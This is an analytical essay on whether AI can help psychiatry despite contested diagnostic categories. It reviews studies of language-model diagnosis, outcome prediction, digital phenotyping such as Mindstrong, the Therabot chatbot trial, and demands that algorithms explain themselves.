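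Nagy (2024), in *Big Bad Feelings*, made a similar argument a year before Oberhaus's book came out. He writes that since DSM-III a diagnosis has been "simply whatever clinicians reliably label", and that this suits machine learning, which also relies on dependable correlations, whatever their causes. That definition goes too far for a diagnosis such as bipolar disorder, which helps a doctor choose a drug. But it describes the training data well, since the model is trained only on the label and not on what happened to the patient afterwards.

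### Reading emotions from faces

Oberhaus draws a parallel with software that infers emotions from faces. Some early researchers hoped it would lead to psychiatric diagnosis, because emotions strongly affect mental health. The software's categories owe much to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who studied the Fore people of Papua New Guinea in the late 1960s to learn whether people with little exposure to outsiders would read faces the same way Americans did.

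Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, a textbook chapter, reprints Ekman's results. In a 1969 study, people matched photographs of faces to emotion words. Among Fore participants tested in their own language, 82 per cent gave the expected answer for happiness, 54 per cent for fear and 45 per cent for surprise. Among Americans, the figures were 97, 88 and 91 per cent. In a 1971 study, Ekman and Wallace Friesen told Fore adults a short story and asked them to pick the matching face from three photographs. Most chose correctly for most emotions.

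Oberhaus objects that this was a multiple-choice test, and the 1971 results varied with the choices offered. The story for fear was about someone alone in a house with a wild pig at the door. When the other two faces showed sadness and disgust, 87 per cent of participants picked the fearful one. When they showed surprise and sadness, only 28 per cent did, which is less than the third expected from guessing.

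Ekman (1993) answered this objection by citing Carroll Izard, who ran similar studies at the same time. Izard had let people describe the faces in their own words and still found agreement across cultures for most emotions. But *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues, 2020) found less agreement in a small, remote society in Tanzania. Asked to say what they saw in six posed faces, 43 Hadza adults gave the expected emotion word 24 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for 45 Americans.

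Some of that gap may come from language. The Hadza often described an action such as crying or looking, and a dictionary of their language contains only 21 clear terms for mental states. So Gendron and colleagues also ran a test in which participants heard a story and chose between two faces. Of 48 Hadza participants, 43 did better than chance when one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant, but only 28 did when the faces were equally unpleasant and equally agitated. People may therefore agree widely on whether a face looks pleasant but much less on which emotion it shows.

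Even complete agreement about the photographs would not show that the person in them felt the emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) discusses an earlier analysis of 87 experiments on how people read faces, and 95 per cent of those experiments used posed expressions. The paper's own large review found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people also show anger in many other ways and scowl for many other reasons, so a scowl alone is poor evidence of anger.

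Technology companies built products on the simpler view. Microsoft's Emotion API sorted faces into seven emotions plus "neutral", and the company said that particular expressions universally communicate these emotions. Barrett and colleagues argue that such software detects facial movements, not emotions. According to Oberhaus, Microsoft has since shut down the programme.

The review by Barrett and colleagues is more cautious than Oberhaus suggests when he says it showed conclusively that emotion recognition doesn't work. It mostly covers human faces, not the performance of particular products, and Barrett and colleagues think facial movements might become informative if researchers also measured the situation. Still, the review supports his general point about labels. People who choose from a short list of emotions agree well about posed faces, and a model can learn their answers almost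 perfectly without learning what anyone feels.

The parallel with diagnosis is imperfect, though. A researcher can ask a scowling man whether he is angry, and most people would trust his answer over the software's output. With depression, the clinician already arrived at the label by asking the patient.

### What the studies count as correct

Recent studies of AI diagnosis report respectable scores, but the scores mean different things because the researchers chose different things as the correct answer.

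In *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the admission notes of 9,923 psychiatric inpatients in China and asked for the most likely diagnosis. They treated the discharge diagnosis, which a senior physician had confirmed, as the correct answer. The best model, GPT-4.0, matched it exactly in 71.7 per cent of cases and came close in another 16.3 per cent. Its rate of exact matches ranged from 61 per cent for patients under 18 to 79 per cent for those aged 60 or over.

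This score measures how often the model's diagnosis matches the hospital's. A psychiatrist had written the notes, so part of the diagnostic work was done before the model received them. Some notes also listed drugs such as lithium, which strongly suggests bipolar disorder. The researchers dropped 2,896 of the original 12,819 cases because the records were incomplete or the diagnosis was unclear. This probably removed many of the patients psychiatrists would have disagreed about.

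Whether 71.7 per cent is a good score depends on how often a second psychiatrist would have matched the discharge diagnosis, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human comparison. They cite an earlier study in which psychiatrists with intermediate experience scored 71.5 per cent on medical records, but the patients were different. The models in the Chinese study ran in January 2025. Current models would probably score higher, though errors in the discharge diagnoses would limit how much higher.

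In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, ten language models and 108 early-career clinicians rated 100 possible symptoms and signs in each of three simulated interviews. The models read transcripts, while the clinicians watched recordings. Ratings were judged against the consensus of an expert panel. The two best models were right 72 per cent of the time and outscored roughly 64 per cent of the clinicians. The study used only three interviews and didn't test diagnosis, but it suggests that a language model can already identify symptoms about as well as an early-career clinician.

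*MentalBench* (2026) comes closest to giving psychiatry labels that everyone can agree on. Psychiatrists turned the DSM-5 rules for 23 disorders into a structured database, and the researchers used it to generate 24,750 fictional cases. Each case has a definite answer because the manual's rules produced it. A model with a perfect score could apply the DSM, which is a real skill, but its score would be no evidence that the DSM's categories group patients correctly.

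The choice of which diagnosis to treat as correct also determines what counts as a model's mistake. Coifman (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, tested language models on 555 interviews, using labels from a structured clinical interview. The models tended to discount symptoms when a person also described protective circumstances. Coifman treats this as a problem to resolve before anyone uses such models in practice. It is a problem when the models are measured against the labels, but clinicians also weigh a patient's circumstances, and psychiatrists disagree about how much weight those circumstances deserve.

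### Different software, different patients

To test whether language models rate depression consistently, Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring methods to make 880 versions of an AI rater. Each version rated the same 189 interviews. Lin took the correct answers from a questionnaire about eight symptoms that the participants had filled in themselves. A score of 10 or more out of 24 on it suggests depression.

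In Lin's main analysis, the choice of model accounted for 30.0 per cent of the variation in scores, while stable differences between participants accounted for only 10.5 per cent. Even among the 540 versions that ranked participants reasonably well, two versions picked at random differed on whether to flag a person in 40 per cent of cases. Even a trivial change, reversing the answer letters so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points.

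Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, ranked people by severity almost equally well. But in a group of 100 people, 30 of whom had reached the questionnaire's threshold, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

Much of this error is systematic, because some raters score everyone too high. Lin used 40 participants' questionnaires to reset each rater's threshold, then tested the raters on everyone else. Accuracy rose from 61 to 75 per cent, and disagreement between raters fell from 40 to 20 per cent. The remaining disagreement was about which people were the most depressed, which resetting thresholds can't fix because it doesn't change how a rater ranks people.

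The largest model in the study had 21 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and bigger models ranked people better. No clinicians rated the interviews, so humans might have disagreed just as much. Still, the study weakens the idea that automation will solve psychiatry's reliability problem. If a clinic changes supplier or installs an update, its patients' scores could change even though the patients haven't.

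### Looking for new groups of patients

Researchers who accept this critique can reply that a model doesn't have to copy the DSM. They can train it to sort patients by their similarities instead of by diagnostic labels, hoping to find groups that psychiatrists have missed.

Drysdale and colleagues (2017) made the best-known attempt to divide depression into subtypes using brain scans, in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*. They scanned people at rest and measured how strongly activity in different parts of the brain rose and fell together. They then used the connections associated with particular symptoms to sort depressed patients into four groups. The groups differed in their symptoms and in how well they responded to magnetic brain stimulation. If the groups were real, "depression" would be at least four conditions, and a scan could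 help to tell them apart.

In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (2019), Dinga and colleagues followed the same procedure with 187 other patients. They also found a very strong relationship between brain connections and symptoms, but it was not statistically significant. It looked strong because the procedure selects the most promising connections out of thousands and then measures the relationship in the same patients. The patients fell most naturally into three groups instead of four. However, a sorting method of this kind will produce groups from almost any data, even when patients vary smoothly with no gaps between them, and these three groups were no more distinct than such data could produce.

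The second study shows that the method can produce convincing subtypes where there may be none. It doesn't prove that the four groups aren't real, because it was smaller and included people with anxiety disorders. Both studies also still relied partly on the manual, since they started with patients whom clinicians had already diagnosed.

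## Can AI help without settled diagnoses?

Oberhaus himself gives a good example of AI that helps people without diagnosing them. Crisis Text Line, an American charity, answers messages from people in acute distress, and its software moves the ones that suggest an immediate risk of suicide to the front of the queue. He told SecureTalk that the system was "very, very effective" at getting help to people in time. The software can pick out the most urgent messages without a definition of depression.

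The same reasoning gives the best argument against his critique. If a model learns to predict an event, such as a hospital admission or a patient stopping a drug, its labels don't depend on a disputed diagnosis, because anyone can check later whether the event happened. Symptom questionnaires involve more judgment, since somebody had to choose the symptoms. But a person who feels much less miserable is better off whether or not depression is a single disease. This shows only that such tools could work, and trials would have to test whether they do.

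### Prediction instead of explanation

Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, makes a bold version of this argument in its podcast episode *How AI Can Help Fix Our Brains*, a conversation with Awais Aftab. Neither man was replying to Oberhaus. Shipper compares the DSM to early attempts to make computers read letters. Programmers tried to write rules for what counts as an A, but people wrote As that didn't fit them. Neural networks did better by learning from many examples, without anyone having to state the rules.

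Shipper wants psychiatry to do the same. Researchers would collect enormous amounts of data about patients, including biological measurements and chat logs, and train a model to predict, for instance, whether the antidepressant sertraline will help a particular person. To predict this well, the model would have to sort patients somehow, perhaps in a way that cuts across the DSM's categories and no human could follow. In many cases, psychiatrists would give up explanations in exchange for predictions.

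Aftab is open to this but more cautious. He already judges diagnoses by their usefulness, so he doesn't object in principle to a useful prediction that lacks a theory. He worries because researchers have been trying this for years, and some models of suicide risk that were at least 90 per cent accurate on the data used to build them did much worse on other groups of people. Shipper replies that text and image generators were also poor until they had more data and computing power, and Aftab agrees that it is too early to give up.

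Even 90 per cent accuracy would be less useful than it sounds, because suicide attempts are rare. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 100,000 will attempt suicide in the next few months, and that a model is right about 90 per cent of them and 90 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 90 of the 100, along with 9,990 people who will not attempt suicide. Fewer than one in a hundred of its warnings will be correct. That may be good enough to decide whose message to answer first, but not to send someone to hospital.

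A more philosophical objection is that predictions don't help patients understand their own illness, and that this understanding affects whether they recover. Someone who believes that their low mood is a permanent fault in the brain may see no point in therapy, even if a model predicts with high confidence that it would help. On this view, data alone can't transform psychiatry, which also needs better theories that patients can use.

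Shipper's history supports the objection. He saw therapists for ten years before he worked out that he had obsessive compulsive disorder. He found the label freeing, and it led him to exposure and response prevention, a therapy in which patients face what they fear without performing their usual rituals. A model could have recommended that therapy years earlier, but he would still have needed a reason to put himself through it. This limits what prediction can achieve, though a correct prediction would still have been useful.

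### Predicting who will recover

The best-known test of whether such predictions carry over to new patients is *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, which Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues published in *Science* in January 2024. They used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs, with 1,513 patients, all diagnosed with schizophrenia. A model had to predict whether each patient's symptoms would be in remission after four weeks, based on 217 facts about the patient at the start, including symptom ratings, blood tests and psychiatric history.

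Chekroud and colleagues' model had an average balanced accuracy of 72 per cent on the patients it was trained on, where chance is 50 per cent. When they trained it on nine-tenths of the patients in a trial and tested it on the rest, the average fell to 60 per cent. When they trained it on one trial and tested it on another, the average fell to 54 per cent, and the model did better than chance in only 3 of the 20 pairs of trials. The average was also 54 per cent when they trained it on four trials and tested it on the fifth.

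Oberhaus could point out that "schizophrenia" may be too broad a category for one model to cover, which Chekroud and colleagues list as one possible reason for their results. But they found little sign that predictions carried over even between the most similar trials. They also suggest that the trials may not have recorded relevant information, such as patients' social circumstances.

In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) blame the method instead. With 217 facts and so few patients, some facts will match the outcome by coincidence, and the model will learn these chance matches. Using just 33 of the facts, mainly symptom ratings, they predicted remission better than chance. When they then added columns of random numbers, the score for one type of model fell from 61 to 53 per cent.

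They also used 18 trials to test something close to Shipper's claim that more data will solve the problem. Increasing the number of training patients from 384 to 4,384 raised balanced accuracy only from 60 to 63 per cent, although the model trained on the larger group reached 68 per cent on three trials it had not seen. The added patients had the same kinds of measurements, whereas Shipper would also want much richer data, which this study did not test.

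Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, trained models on two very different groups, 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 in their first episode of psychosis. Those trained on either group predicted remission in the other with a balanced accuracy of about 65 per cent, though they worked better for some demographic groups than for others.

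So later work has improved on the failure reported in *Science*, but 65 per cent is still weak. If 30 per cent of patients reach remission, and the model is right about 65 per cent of those who do and 65 per cent of those who don't, a patient predicted to reach remission has a 44 per cent chance of it and a patient predicted not to has a 19 per cent chance. Coutts and colleagues suggest that when the model predicts no remission, doctors might start clozapine, a drug for psychosis that other drugs haven't helped, earlier than usual. Clozapine can have dangerous side effects, and many doctors would want more evidence than this before starting it early.

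Models have done better at the less ambitious task of predicting which patients will do badly in treatment. *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care*, a Dutch study of 6,452 patients, reports that models built from routine records at one organisation worked about as well at two others. Given one patient who would do badly and one who wouldn't, the models ranked the pair correctly 77 to 80 per cent of the time. A clinic could use these predictions to decide whom to check on sooner.

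### Choosing a treatment

A doctor can know which patients will recover without knowing which treatment to give them. In the trials that Hieronymus and colleagues collected, 36 per cent of the patients who stayed on an antipsychotic for four weeks were in remission, compared with 31 per cent of those who stayed on a placebo. This suggests that a model that predicts remission mostly identifies people who would have improved anyway.

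Zhukovsky, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *A precision medicine trial of bupropion and sertraline for major depressive disorder*, used brain scans, computer tasks and personal details to try to predict which of the two antidepressants would suit each patient. For sertraline, the personal detail that counted most was whether the patient had a job. They then gave some patients the drug that matched their markers and others a drug that didn't. Sixteen of the 26 matched patients responded, compared with 14 of the 21 mismatched patients. The trial found no benefit from matching, but it was too small to rule one out. Zhukovsky and colleagues also report a "66.8% boost in response rate", but this appears to compare patients whose markers were good for both drugs (10 of 14 responded) with patients whose markers were good for neither (3 of 7).

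PETRUSHKA, a much simpler web program from the University of Oxford, did better. It ranks antidepressants for an individual patient. According to *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, it combines predictions based on earlier trials and health records with the patient's view of which side effects would be hardest to live with. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) describes a trial of 520 adults with major depression in Brazil, Canada and the UK. Within eight weeks, 17 per cent of the patients whose doctors used PETRUSHKA had stopped taking their antidepressant, compared with 27 per cent of those who received usual care. The University of Oxford (2026) says PETRUSHKA is the first clinical prediction tool in mental health shown to be effective.

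This is good evidence that software can help people with an ill-defined condition. The patients did have a DSM diagnosis, but the main outcome was whether they were still taking their pills, which can be measured without a theory of depression. It is weaker evidence for Shipper's programme. The tool made no difference to symptoms at eight weeks. At 24 weeks its users were less depressed, by about two points on a 27-point questionnaire, but only around half the participants supplied that score, and they knew which group they were in. The trial also can't separate the effect of the predictions from that of asking patients which side effects they minded. Gregory Simon, who wrote an accompanying editorial, credits patients' preferences.

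Psychiatric Times also reports that PETRUSHKA made no significant difference for patients of psychiatrists. Simon suggests this is because psychiatrists already know the drugs well. That may be true, but only 33 of the 493 patients in the main analysis were outside primary care, which is too few to show whether PETRUSHKA helps such patients.

### What happened to Mindstrong

Digital phenotyping was supposed to provide the richer data. Its most prominent company was Mindstrong, which Thomas Insel co-founded after leaving the National Institute of Mental Health. In 2018 Insel told the consultancy Oliver Wyman that the company's app recorded how people typed, tapped and scrolled, but never what they wrote. Mindstrong hoped to use these patterns to measure brain function continuously and to act as a "digital smoke alarm" that would warn of a relapse in time to prevent a crisis. Insel also described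 a study in which 5,000 people admitted to a trauma centre would use the app, so that researchers could predict who would develop PTSD.

Mindstrong's published evidence was much thinner than this. Paul Dagum, another of the founders, reported a company study in *Digital biomarkers of cognitive function* (2018). In it, 27 young adults took memory and reasoning tests and then used their phones normally for a week. Dagum derived 1,035 measurements from each person's taps and swipes, and predicted each participant's test scores with a model built from the other 26. The correlations between predicted and real scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. These are strikingly high, but they come from very few people, and Dagum called the results preliminary. He didn't test whether the app could predict a relapse or help a patient.

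A larger test, apparently the trauma study that Insel had described, came out in June 2026. In *Smartphone Keystroke Biomarkers as Predictors of Adverse Neuropsychiatric Sequelae After Trauma*, Short, An and colleagues (2026) studied 1,072 people who had installed Mindstrong's app after a visit to an emergency department, most of them after a car crash. People who typed more slowly tended to report more pain, mental fatigue and reliving of the trauma, but the correlations were at most 0.25, so typing speed accounted for at most about 6 per cent of the variation between people. A smoke alarm would depend on changes in a person's typing, but these were even less informative about whether the person was getting better or worse, with correlations of 0.10 or less.

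Oberhaus's argument about labels doesn't explain this result well. Short and colleagues compared typing with individual symptoms, which they chose to fit the Research Domain Criteria that Insel had promoted as an alternative to the DSM. They found only a weak link even without the disputed categories.

By then Mindstrong had closed. *Inside Mindstrong's unraveling* (Ravindranath, 2023) reports that the company raised $160 million and ended up as an ordinary counselling site. Former employees told Ravindranath they had felt intense pressure, including from investors, to sell a product they didn't think was ready. Dagum said he had spent too much time on the road when he should have been in the lab. MedTech Dive (2023) reports that Mindstrong filed to lay off 128 people and sold its technology to SonderMind, a company that matches patients with therapists. Insel had left in 2019, and Mad in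 America's *How Mindstrong’s Rush to Roll Out a ‘Smoke Alarm’ for Mental Illness* quotes him as saying the idea might still have been right.

Oberhaus suspects that Mindstrong closed because its technology didn't work, and he is right that the company never published evidence that the technology helped patients. But a company can also fail because it sells too early or runs out of funding, so the keystroke study is better evidence about the method than the closure is.

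Other recent studies are a little more encouraging. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* (2026) describes models that used phone and watch data from 195 people with depression to predict how another 50 felt at particular moments. The models beat chance on 12 of 15 questions. *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* (2026), which covers a full year, reports that such data improved on a simple forecast from a person's own past scores for only some participants, and not by enough to justify clinical use. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (2026), only 2 per cent of studies in the field checked their models on an outside group, and the typical sample was about 60 people.

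### Chatbots and access to care

The case for treatment without a settled diagnosis is stronger, because a chatbot can help someone without predicting anything. The best-known test of such treatment is the 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College and based on a language model. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. This is a large effect by the usual standards of psychology, and the effects on anxiety and eating concerns were medium to large.

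The Therabot researchers used scores on screening questionnaires, rather than clinicians' diagnoses, to select participants and measure success. The results therefore don't depend on whether two psychiatrists would have agreed on a participant's diagnosis. They still depend partly on the DSM, because the depression questionnaire covers the manual's nine symptoms. But if people report sleeping better and feeling less hopeless, that has some value under any theory of depression.

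The comparison with a waiting list is a more serious problem. In a letter that MindSite News published as *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, the psychologist Linda Michaels points out that people usually feel better when they talk about their problems, even if they talk to a pet or write in a journal. She also objects that the chatbot's developer ran the trial, that it was short, and that symptom scores leave out much of what people want from therapy, such as better relationships. A two-week trial in 2017 gave an earlier chatbot, Woebot, a tougher comparison. Students who used it became less depressed than students who received an e-book about depression, but the trial had only 70 participants and Woebot's developers ran it.

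The Therabot trial thus leaves open whether a chatbot is as good as a therapist, or even whether it is better than a diary. It does test whether a chatbot is better than waiting for care, which is the choice many people face. In *Dr. Bot* (2025), Charlotte Blease, a health researcher at Uppsala University, argues more broadly that AI should be compared with the care people actually get. She argues that many patients struggle to see a doctor at all, and that the doctors they do see are often tired and make mistakes.

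Aftab makes much the same point about his own profession. He thinks an AI could already conduct a better diagnostic interview than the average clinician, since it would have time to ask about details that a doctor with ten minutes has to skip. He also welcomes people using ChatGPT for milder problems, though he thinks more entrenched ones may need a relationship with a human. Unlike Weizenbaum, he sees no indignity in turning to an AI for help, and he notes that human clinicians can be arrogant and dismissive.

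Wider access is a good reason to offer a chatbot that helps a little, but not one that does harm, because a harmful treatment hurts more people as its use spreads. In the Therabot trial, staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when they saw a risk. Someone alone with a general-purpose chatbot has no such protection, so the trial's results don't show that such use is safe. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* (2025), whose contributors include Jacobson and Dagum, presents the experts' separate answers instead of a joint position because there was so little consensus on such matters.

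### Have psychiatry's results got worse?

Oberhaus also distrusts new technology in psychiatry because of the field's history. He told SecureTalk that psychiatry is the only field of medicine whose results have become markedly worse in recent decades, despite billions of dollars of research. He cited record rates of suicide, youth depression and drug overdose deaths.

He is right that the American trend has been bad. The suicide rate rose by more than a third between 2000 and 2018 and has stayed close to that level. But the rate isn't a record, since it was higher during the Great Depression. Overdose deaths also fell by about a quarter in 2024, the year before the interview. The World Health Organization estimates that the worldwide suicide rate fell by 36 per cent between 2000 and 2019. It would be odd to credit psychiatry with that fall or to blame it for the whole American rise.

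A national suicide rate depends on how many people become desperate, how many of them get treatment, how well the treatment works and how easily they can find a lethal method. Suppose that treatment halves the risk but only a third of the people at risk receive it. If the number at risk grows by 30 per cent, suicides will also rise by 30 per cent, even though the treatment works as well as before. In Britain, suicides fell sharply in the 1960s and early 1970s as the country switched to a non-poisonous household gas, a change unrelated to psychiatry.

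Youth depression rates are an even worse measure for Oberhaus to use. He also told SecureTalk that he suspects mental disorders are increasing because of the way psychiatrists define them. If so, the increase isn't evidence that patients are doing worse.

A better version of his complaint is that many more people in several rich countries now receive treatment for depression than in the 1980s, yet depression hasn't become less common. Johan Ormel and colleagues examined this puzzle in 2022 and concluded that treatments probably work less well, and for less time, in ordinary practice than published trials suggest. Insel, however, said in 2018 that very few patients fail to respond to treatment and that the real challenge is getting it to them. That is too optimistic, since Zhukovsky and colleagues put the response rate to a first antidepressant in primary care at 30 to 50 per cent. The evidence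 points more to stagnation than to decline, and stagnation is as much a reason to try new tools as to distrust them.

### Should an algorithm have to explain itself?

Oberhaus hopes the tools will succeed, but he asks for data showing that they help patients more than a human would. He also wants to hold them to the standards that apply to psychiatrists, including confidentiality. He says that Crisis Text Line let a company that made call-centre chatbots train its models on people's messages in return for shares. A psychiatrist who did the same, he says, would at least lose their licence. Many therapy chatbots avoid American medical privacy law because their makers market them as "wellness" products.

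Oberhaus's most demanding standard is explanation. A psychiatrist who makes a diagnosis or prescribes a drug has to tell the patient why, and the patient can question the reasons or go to someone else. He thinks that an algorithm that can't explain its answers shouldn't be used in the clinic, and that a psychiatrist who relies on one without knowing how it reached its answer is acting irresponsibly.

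This seems fair even though Oberhaus thinks psychiatrists don't know what causes mental disorders, because a psychiatrist can still give reasons for a decision. She can say which symptoms led her to the diagnosis, how similar patients did on the drug and what the alternatives are. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder on this basis for decades, without an agreed account of how it works.

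Some algorithms could meet the same standard. Coutts and colleagues cut their model of remission from 91 variables to eight or nine and still reached a balanced accuracy of 65 per cent, and a doctor could go through that many answers with a patient. The huge model that Shipper imagines could not meet the standard. A chatbot would not meet it just by giving a plausible reason when asked, because the reason may have little to do with how it arrived at its answer. Psychiatrists' explanations may have the same fault, and Shipper suggests that good clinicians rely partly on a feel for a case that they can't fully put into words.

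Oberhaus's two demands can also conflict. Suppose several good trials showed that an opaque program halved the rate of relapse. By his test of results, doctors should use it, but his rule about explanation would forbid it. For choosing an antidepressant, the trial results should probably take priority, since a patient can stop taking a drug that doesn't suit them. The explanation rule makes much more sense when a hospital uses a risk score to detain someone, because that person needs to know what the decision was based on to challenge it.
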